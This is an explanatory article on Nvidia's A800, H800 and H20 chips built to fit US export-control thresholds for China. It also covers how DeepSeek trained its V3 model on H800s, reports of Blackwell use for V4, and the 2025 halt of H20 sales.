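# Nvidia's AI chips for China: the A800, H800 and H20 under US export controls

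## The 2022 export limit and the A800 and H800

The A800, H800 and H20 are AI chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Each is a version of a faster chip that US export controls kept out of the Chinese market, cut down enough to fall under the legal limit at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced these limits in 2022. Washington later restricted each of the three chips as well. By early December 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping even the H200 to China, although Washington had licensed that full-strength chip for sale there.

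### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit or GPU, does many multiplications at once. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying its input by them, layer after layer. Developers set the parameters through training, in which they repeatedly feed in data, measure the error in the output and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Inference means using the finished model to produce answers. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips on a single job for weeks, while inference consists of many small jobs that can each run on a few chips or even one.

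Manufacturers quote a chip's computing speed in trillions of operations per second at a stated precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Physics simulations often need 64 bits, while AI work mostly needs only 16 or 8. Training AI models depends heavily on computing speed.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, matters most for inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the parameters again for each token. If a model takes up 40 gigabytes and the chip reads 2,000 gigabytes per second, each pass takes a fiftieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

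Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data. A model with 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 350 gigabytes. The larger version of Nvidia's A100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across at least five chips, and training needs far more memory. Chips that share a model must repeatedly exchange intermediate results. Inside a server, they do this over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast link. A slower connection called PCIe links each chip to the rest of the machine, and network cables connect the servers.

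### The letter and the rule

The first limit came on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed an export licence to send the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing, which Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) reprinted in part. The requirement also covered future chips that matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) explained that BIS can send such an "is informed" letter to a single company when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use, but rarely does. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia estimated up to $400 million of sales were at risk.

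Six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS released a general rule, and its provisions on AI chips took effect on 21 October. The preamble linked advanced chips to China's military planning, autonomous weapons, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance of citizens (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Most licence applications would face a presumption of denial. In a public briefing, Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler (2022) described a broader aim. She said the United States had previously been content with a relative advantage in such technologies but would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible". She also said BIS had written the rule narrowly, to cover only the most advanced chips and minimise disruption to trade.

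That narrowness shows in the definition of a controlled chip, which has two conditions joined by an "and". A chip needed a licence for China only if it met both:

- Its total transfer rate to and from other chips, in both directions and over all inputs and outputs, was 600 gigabytes per second or more. Traffic with volatile memory, the chip's working memory, did not count.
- Its score, the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more.

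Multiplying by bit length puts different precisions on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, the same as a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. BIS has called this score total processing performance (TPP) since 2023.

The technical notes closed some loopholes. Exporters had to calculate a chip's score from the highest speeds that the manufacturer claimed in any manual or brochure. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, so a software lock that a customer could undo would not have exempted a chip. One note favoured manufacturers by counting only the lower "dense" speed, which excludes the gains from sparsity. Sparsity is a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and it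 doubles the speeds on Nvidia's datasheets.

### How Nvidia's chips measured up

Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits and an NVLink speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits, the speed doubles to 624 trillion and the score stays the same. The A100 was 4 percent above the score threshold and, counting only NVLink, exactly at the transfer speed threshold, so BIS had evidently set the limits with this chip in mind.

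The A800 computes as fast as the A100, the chip it replaced, but has a slower link to other chips. Lenovo Press, which publishes product guides for the server maker Lenovo, describes NVLink speed as the only difference between the two, with the A800 running at 400 gigabytes per second. The slower link left one of the new test's two conditions unmet, so the A800 needed no licence under that test.

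The H100, the first chip in Nvidia's next generation, Hopper, exceeded the limits by much more. The reseller Source Code lists it at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with sparsity. The dense figure is half that, about 989. The table in Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* confirms this for the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed. The dense figure gives the H100 a score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, and its link runs at 900 gigabytes per second.

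For the China version, the H800, Nvidia again cut the link to 400. The plug-in card in Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* reaches 1,513 trillion operations with sparsity, or about 757 without, for a score near 12,100. (The card draws 350 watts, against up to 700 for the H100 module, which helps to explain its lower speed.)

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Score | NVLink (GB/s) | NVLink plus PCIe (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 test |
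|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 | No |
| H100 (module) | about 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 (card) | about 757 | about 12,100 | 400 | 528 | No |

The rule counted the combined transfer rate of all a chip's connections, including PCIe. The H800's PCIe connection accounts for 128 GB/s, which may be why Nvidia set NVLink at 400 GB/s rather than just under the 600 GB/s limit.

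Nvidia could also have complied by reducing computing speed instead of link speed. Cutting the A100's computing speed by just under 4 percent would have brought its score below 4,800 and let it keep its full link speed. The H100 would have had to lose about 70 percent of its computing speed, so for Hopper chips a slower link was by far the smaller sacrifice.

Nvidia also cut back the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, although the chip test did not require it. The H100 does at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and 67 × 64 is 4,288, which is below the test's threshold. A likelier reason, inferred from the October rule, is its separate provision on supercomputers in China. That provision applied to machines capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits within a set physical volume. On paper, about 1,500 H100s reach that figure, and large AI clusters contain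 more chips than that. Weak 64-bit arithmetic would keep a cluster of H800s outside the definition. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2023) described a ceiling on high-precision arithmetic as one half of the chip limit itself, which seems to confuse the two provisions.

### What the slower link cost

How much a buyer lost depended on what the chips were for. A model that fits on one chip doesn't use NVLink, so for that kind of inference an A800 performed the same as an A100. Training on many servers also sends a lot of traffic over the network, which the cut to NVLink didn't affect. In *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings* (2022), a call with investors, Nvidia described networking gear that ran at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. Even the reduced NVLink, at 200 gigabytes per second each way, is four times as fast.

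The reduced link speed between chips hurts jobs that split each layer of a model across the chips in one server. Each chip computes part of the layer, and the chips must combine their results before the next layer can start, so they use the link at every layer of every step. Very large models are often trained this way, and inference on a model too big for one chip has the same problem on a smaller scale.

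Naveen Rao, then head of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train models on limited hardware, estimated in the Taipei Times report that the H800's link would slow a system by 10 to 30 percent. If a training run on H100s spends a fraction *f* of its time waiting for NVLink, going from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second makes the waiting 2.25 times as long and lengthens the whole run by 1.25 × *f*. Rao's range therefore corresponds roughly to a run that spends between 8 and 24 percent of its time waiting. For the A800, where the waiting grows only by half, the same fractions give a slowdown of 4 to 12 percent. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. Rao thought there were "ways to get around all this algorithmically", and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later found some when it trained its V3 model on H800s.

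But Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called the A800's link a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). An unnamed industry source told the Taipei Times that a training run might cost $20 million in China instead of $10 million. That figure assumes a chip half as fast, a much larger slowdown than Rao estimated. The source said even that cost would not stop a company like Alibaba or Baidu. The Chinese technology company Tencent expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. That is the gain over what Chinese firms already had, so it is little help in judging how far the H800 fell short of the H100.

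Nvidia said in its defence, in the same report, that the rule required "an expanding gap between the two markets". Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected the gap to widen quickly as training requirements doubled every six to 12 months. The gap in link speed did widen, since the A800 had two thirds of the A100's link speed and the H800 had only 44 percent of the H100's. But the rule did not limit the computing speed of a chip with a slow link. An H800 card scored about 2.4 times as high as an A800, and Chinese buyers could get it without a licence. For AI training, this increase probably mattered more than the slower link.

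### Launch, sales and the end of both chips

Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, after Reuters found Chinese computer sellers advertising it. A spokesperson said the chip had gone into production in the third quarter, so Nvidia was working on it by the time the rule took effect. The spokesperson also said that it met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which closely follows the wording of the rule. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment. The H800 followed in March 2023. By then the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* (2023), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Chinese start-ups to look forward to "excellent cloud capabilities" from all three. BIS did not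 reply when Reuters asked about the chips that May.

On the November 2022 call, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that alternative products had largely offset the revenue lost to the restrictions in China, although demand there was soft. The H800 was not yet shipping in high volume in May 2023. By that October, the research firm SemiAnalysis put shipments of the A800 and H800 to China at "hundreds of thousands of units". *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also judged the two chips' performance in real AI work nearly identical to that of the originals.

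Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* attributed 20 to 25 percent of data-centre revenue over the preceding quarters to China and other destinations that had just come under new restrictions. For the quarter to October 2023, that share would be $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion. Chinese sales of the A800 and H800 must have been lower, because the range also includes several other products and sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

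In its report for the quarter to April 2023, Nvidia warned investors that the government could change the rules at any time to cover the A800 and H800, and that the company might then be left with stock it could not sell. On 17 October 2023 BIS announced a new rule that dropped the bandwidth condition, which put both chips over the limit on their scores alone. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips.

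Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and had been trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). The 2024 orders, from Alibaba, Baidu, TikTok owner ByteDance and others, were worth more than $5 billion. Nvidia told investors in November that sales to the affected countries would fall sharply in the coming quarter, but that growth elsewhere would more than make up for it.

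## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, 14 months after the H800 came under export control. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek published the cost of the training run and described how it was engineered.

### The run and its cost

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a token goes through one expert that all tokens share and eight that the model picks for it from a pool of 256.

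DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the run into three stages:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on the 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
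| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days (2.664 million chip-hours divided by 2,048 chips). The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation experiment removes one component to see how much it contributes). The total also excludes salaries, since it is just chip-hours multiplied by the rental price.

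Is so little computing believable? DeepSeek's numbers at least agree with one another. In a later paper on hardware, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the work at about 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours, that comes to 386 trillion operations per second for each chip. The same engineers measured 385 trillion when they timed V3's training on 2,048 chips, or 39 percent of the H800's top speed at 16 bits. (That top speed works out at about 989 trillion, the same as the H100's, because DeepSeek had the module version of the H800 and not the slower plug-in card.)

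Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an outside analysis from November 2026, similarly calculates from V3's size and data that a run of two to three months would need 2,000 to 2,500 chips. So $5.6 million is a plausible price for the final run.

### Working around the slow link

DeepSeek's servers each held eight H800s. The chip's reduced NVLink offers 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. To compensate, the company gave each server eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per chip, which each carry 50 gigabytes per second in each direction.

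Zhao and colleagues responded most directly to the slow NVLink connection by training without tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several chips and suffers most when that connection is slow. They still used it for some inference. Tensor parallelism also saves memory, since each chip holds only a slice of each layer, so without it the team had to save memory in other ways. They recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, stored others in fewer bits, and moved a running average of the parameters to the servers' ordinary memory.

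They divided the model in two other ways:

- **Pipeline parallelism** cuts the stack of layers into consecutive stages, here 16, and places them on different chips. Data passes from one stage to the next, so the stages need to communicate only where they meet.
- **Expert parallelism** spreads the experts of each layer over many chips, here 64 chips in eight servers, with four of the 256 experts on each chip.

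Expert parallelism creates a lot of traffic between chips. At every expert layer, each token must go to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results must come back. In V3 this communication took about as long as the computation, so the chips would have been idle about half the time if they had done one after the other.

DeepSeek reduced the time lost to transferring data between GPUs with a scheduling method called DualPipe. Training alternates between a forward pass, which produces the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe splits both into smaller steps and pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. The GPUs compute on one batch while transferring the other's data, and with the right balance the transfers add almost no time.

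DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the time that stages sit idle but requires a second copy of the parameters. In timings from Zhao and colleagues, idle time still took up 2.06 seconds of a 19.9-second training step, or about 10 percent.

Moving the data also used up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them (15 percent) to pass data between the network and NVLink. The fast multiplication circuits in those 20 units sat idle, so the engineers asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for moving data.

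Finally, the team changed the model itself to suit the network. A token whose eight experts sat in eight different servers would have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers, and so to at most four crossings. The token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink passes it to any other chips there that need it. NVLink's usable bandwidth of 160 gigabytes per second is 3.2 times the network's 50, so NVLink can deliver a token to an average of 3.2 experts per server in the time one crossing takes. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used 13 experts per token (4 × 3.2, rounded) instead of eight with no extra communication time.

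### What would have paid on any chip

Zhao and colleagues present all of this as design for the H800, but only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism clearly comes from the cut to NVLink made for export. The four-server limit reduces traffic on the network, which that cut did not slow. A cluster of H100s with the same network cards would have had the same bottleneck, and DeepSeek had already used a similar limit in its previous model, V2. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DualPipe shortens the gaps in the pipeline even when there is little communication to hide. Most of the traffic came from the choice of a mixture-of-experts model, which also brought the largest saving. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion operations per token in training, almost ten times as many as V3.

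Training at 8 bits is just as useful on chips without the export restrictions. In theory it doubles the speed of multiplication compared with 16 bits and halves the data traffic when tokens are sent to their experts. Because 8-bit numbers have larger rounding errors, DeepSeek scaled them in small groups, such as 128 values at a time, so that one unusually large value would not spoil the precision of all the others. Hopper chips also keep only about 14 bits when they add up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so the software moved the running total to more precise storage after every 128 products. On two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of 16-bit training. The H100 adds 8-bit products with the same limited precision, so none of these techniques was a response to export controls.

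Another saving comes from multi-head latent attention, which mainly helps inference. For each new token, the chip has to read the KV cache, a record of the text so far. DeepSeek's method compresses this record to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1.

DeepSeek's later work suggests that a moderate link speed can be enough for models of this type. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the team's next generation of models, which removed the limit on how many servers a token can reach. It also reports that, for the largest V4 model, each gigabyte per second of link speed can hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations per second. By that rule, a chip that sustains 1,000 trillion operations per second needs about 163 gigabytes per second. The H800's reduced NVLink nominally offers 200 in each direction, but a network card offers only 50. The network is therefore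 the tighter constraint for this kind of model, although the 2022 rule had pushed Nvidia to cut NVLink.

How much time the cut cost DeepSeek is unknown, because there is no published run of the same model on H100s to compare.

### Did V3 show that the controls had failed?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day, which TechSpot attributed to the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the usual resources. Many people concluded that export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had caught up with American ones on cut-down chips for less than $6 million.

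In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called that cost figure misleading because it covered only part of the total cost. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s (a later chip for China) on order. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. The analysis put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

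These numbers are consistent with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's figure is the rental value of 2,048 chips for about two months, while this estimate covers the cost of everything the company had available for experiments. The estimate is the better guide to what a competitor would need, because the final run depended on earlier experiments. By this estimate, V3's cluster was about 4 percent of DeepSeek's Hopper chips.

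Another reply is that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China from its launch in March 2023 until that October. Patel and colleagues thought this lag in the controls was the key to how DeepSeek had acquired such a large cluster. V3 is therefore good evidence against the 2022 rule, which didn't limit computing speed if the link between chips was slow enough, but it is little evidence about the stricter rule of October 2023. The timing doesn't explain the 10,000 H100s in the estimate. The H100 had needed a licence for China since August 2022, so those chips got past the controls unless they had a licence or were outside the country.

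V3's efficiency was also closer to the existing trend than it seemed. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to about a quarter each year. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, so at that rate the computing needed to match it would have fallen by more than half by V3's release. They also expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published methods almost immediately, in which case the side with more chips would still have the advantage.

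DeepSeek itself has described chips as its constraint. The network it built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over 2,000. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, used to say that the company was short of high-end chips and not of money, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site about DeepSeek's first round of outside funding. (By then it apparently needed money too, as it was raising about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion.)

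The engineers also calculated how much faster V3 could run inference on better hardware. V3 could produce at most about 67 tokens per second for one user with its experts spread over servers joined by 400-gigabit network cards. The theoretical limit would be about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's 2026 models

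DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion. There is strong evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of them. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips, according to Arab News's version of the story.

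Technical evidence followed in November from Unemployment Labs. Training starts from random values, and traces of them survive in the finished model. The lab searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce those traces. V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, all Blackwell chips. V3 matched Hopper chips, although the method can't tell an H800 from an H100. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

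The match shows only which chip created the starting values. A developer could then train the model on other chips, but it is hard to see why DeepSeek would use scarce Blackwells just to start one. The match also doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Some Chinese developers use chips abroad. One of them, Moonshot AI, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to them (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

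If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwells inside China, the controls failed because enforcement failed, whereas in 2023 they failed because the H800, a legal chip, turned out to be good enough. Training on Blackwells would also mean that DeepSeek still preferred restricted American chips to the Chinese ones it could buy freely.

Huawei's Ascend chips have so far mattered more for running DeepSeek's models than for training them. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that V4 launched with "full support" from Huawei chips, and DeepSeek tested V4's communication method on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. A Huawei-led team later trained V4-Pro further on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). This was post-training, a stage that accounted for less than 0.2 percent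 of the chip-hours used to train V3.

DeepSeek now wants to do the main training on Ascends as well. Liang told investors that this was a priority and that he expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the company plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for V5 in 2027. The hard part will be keeping some 10,000 chips communicating efficiently and recovering when some fail, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026). Huxiu expects the outcome to become clear only after 2027, and full delivery and assessment to take until at least 2028.

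## The 2023 rule and the H20, from design to suspended sales

Nvidia had a new chip for China, the H20, ready within weeks of the October 2023 rule that ended sales of the A800 and H800. The H20 does arithmetic far more slowly than the H800 but reads its memory faster than the H100. Nvidia sold it until April 2025, when the US government stopped the sales. Three months later the US government agreed to allow them again, but the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

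### What the new rule measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the bandwidth condition because, according to the text of the rule, it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. That describes the A800 and H800 well. (In one reply to commenters, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate test. This looks like a mistake, because the new definition of a restricted chip has no such test.)

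The main measure is still total processing performance (TPP), the score from 2022, which BIS now defined more exactly:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

An AI chip mostly performs multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Datasheets count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the dense speed on the datasheet times the bit length, as before.

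The new measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia had split the H100 into four, each quarter would have had a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip, about 19. Only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an old process.

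For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS |

After a notification, the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence, according to BIS's press release of 17 October, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The figure of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimetres, nearly the same size as the H100's. BIS may have chosen it so that small chips could have no more computing power per square millimetre than a full-size chip at the TPP limit.

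Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and need only a notification above it. BIS also extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, because some had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

### How Nvidia fitted the H20 under the limits

A week after the announcement, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules", even with an entirely new design. They thought the density limit would push Nvidia back to something like the V100, a chip from 2017. Sixteen days later, on 9 November, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within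 a month.

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. Because its TPP is below 2,400 and its performance density is below 3.2, the H20 does not require even a notification.

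Nvidia had little room on either TPP or performance density. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6, so a chip would have needed more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of the H20. That made 2,400 the practical ceiling for a single-die chip, and the H20 is 1.3 percent below it. At the H20's TPP, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit of 3.2. Nvidia used a full-size Hopper die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, and the disabled parts still count towards the area.

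The L20 and L2 are smaller chips with slower memory. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of about 3.1, again just under the limit. The L2's density is over 5, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below the 1,600 at which the density limit starts to apply.

The October prediction was close on arithmetic speed. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 125 trillion for the V100 and 989 trillion for the H100. But Patel and colleagues had also predicted that no chip allowed under the rule could run large language models efficiently. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and BIS had just removed the limit on links between chips. The H20 therefore has the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second, and its memory bandwidth is about 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and 0.9 for the V100.

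### Why the H20 can beat the H100 at inference

In their November article, Patel and colleagues wrote that the H20 was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at language-model inference. The chip was not yet in mass production, so they probably calculated this from its specifications. IFP repeated the figure in April 2025 but took it from SemiAnalysis, so IFP's report does not independently confirm it.

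The figure is plausible because memory bandwidth usually matters most for inference. The H20 has 19 percent more bandwidth (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35), which accounts for nearly all of the claimed advantage. Its larger memory, 96 gigabytes against 80, may explain the rest.

The advantage depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. Operators usually batch requests, so the chip reads the model's parameters once and uses them to generate one token for each request. A bigger batch needs more arithmetic, but the chip doesn't have to read the parameters any more often.

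Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits, which fills 70 gigabytes. Reading it takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 20.9. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which takes the H20 0.47 milliseconds and the H100 0.07. If a chip computes while it reads, each step takes as long as the slower of the two tasks:

| Requests in the batch | H20 (ms per step) | H100 (ms per step) | Faster chip |
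|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 20.9 | H20, by 19 percent |
| 32 | 17.5 | 20.9 | H20, by 19 percent |
| 44 | 20.8 | 20.9 | About equal |
| 128 | 60.5 | 20.9 | H100, 2.9 times as fast |
| 512 | 242 | 36 | H100, 6.7 times as fast |

Arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at 37 requests at once, and the H100 becomes faster than the H20 at about 44. The crossover is the same for a model of any size, because memory reads and arithmetic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

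This calculation leaves out the KV cache, the record of the text so far. Each request has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading it, and long conversations favour the H20. Processing the user's prompt favours the H100, because a chip handles all the prompt's words together and is limited mainly by its arithmetic speed.

Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 also suit the H20. Each token in V3 uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so an expert handles on average only one token in 32. For an expert to receive 44 tokens at once, the batch needs about 1,400. This may partly explain the jump in H20 orders that Reuters reported in February 2025, as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models.

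### Training on the H20

Training is a different matter. A chip in training processes thousands of tokens at a time, so arithmetic is the bottleneck, and the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's speed. DeepSeek's H800s sustained about 386 trillion operations per second while training V3, which is more than the H20 could reach in theory even at 8 bits. To finish the same run in the same 54 days at the same efficiency, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s. (The H20's faster NVLink might have reduced that number a little.)

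A company with enough H20s can still train a large model. Tencent seems to have done so with Hunyuan-Large, although the evidence is thin. The model's published code mentions H20s, but its instructions cover only fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model that has already been trained. IFP calculated that the full training would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s.

By early 2025, companies were also using inference to develop models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well, and developers also use models to write training data for other models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 get better results by writing at length before they answer. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued on these grounds that the United States should restrict China's inference capacity too. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export limits, or restricting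 any data-centre chip packaged with the kind of fast memory that already needed a licence when sold separately.

### The halt in April 2025

IFP estimated that China already had about a million H20s by April 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least another $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each.

IFP thought these sales were probably already illegal under the separate rule on supercomputers. That rule covers any machine in China that reaches 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet, in addition to its 64-bit limit. By IFP's count, about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit limit, so the three buyers would have had to split their order into almost 500 clusters to stay legal. IFP's count uses the chip's speed in TF32, a format less precise than full 32-bit arithmetic. At the H20's full 32-bit speed, the limit is about 4,500 chips and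 the order would fill some 300 clusters. It is still hard to believe that anyone planned to build that many small clusters.

The government gave a similar reason on 9 April, when it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China because buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer there or divert them to one. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", according to a filing in which Nvidia (2025) warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*). Washington had dropped bandwidth from the general rule eighteen months earlier, and was now using it again to stop the H20. It also restricted the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

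The charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold stock and for supplies that Nvidia had committed to buy. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion of them, according to the company's statement in TipRanks. Without the charge, its gross margin would have been 71.3 percent instead of 61.0 percent.

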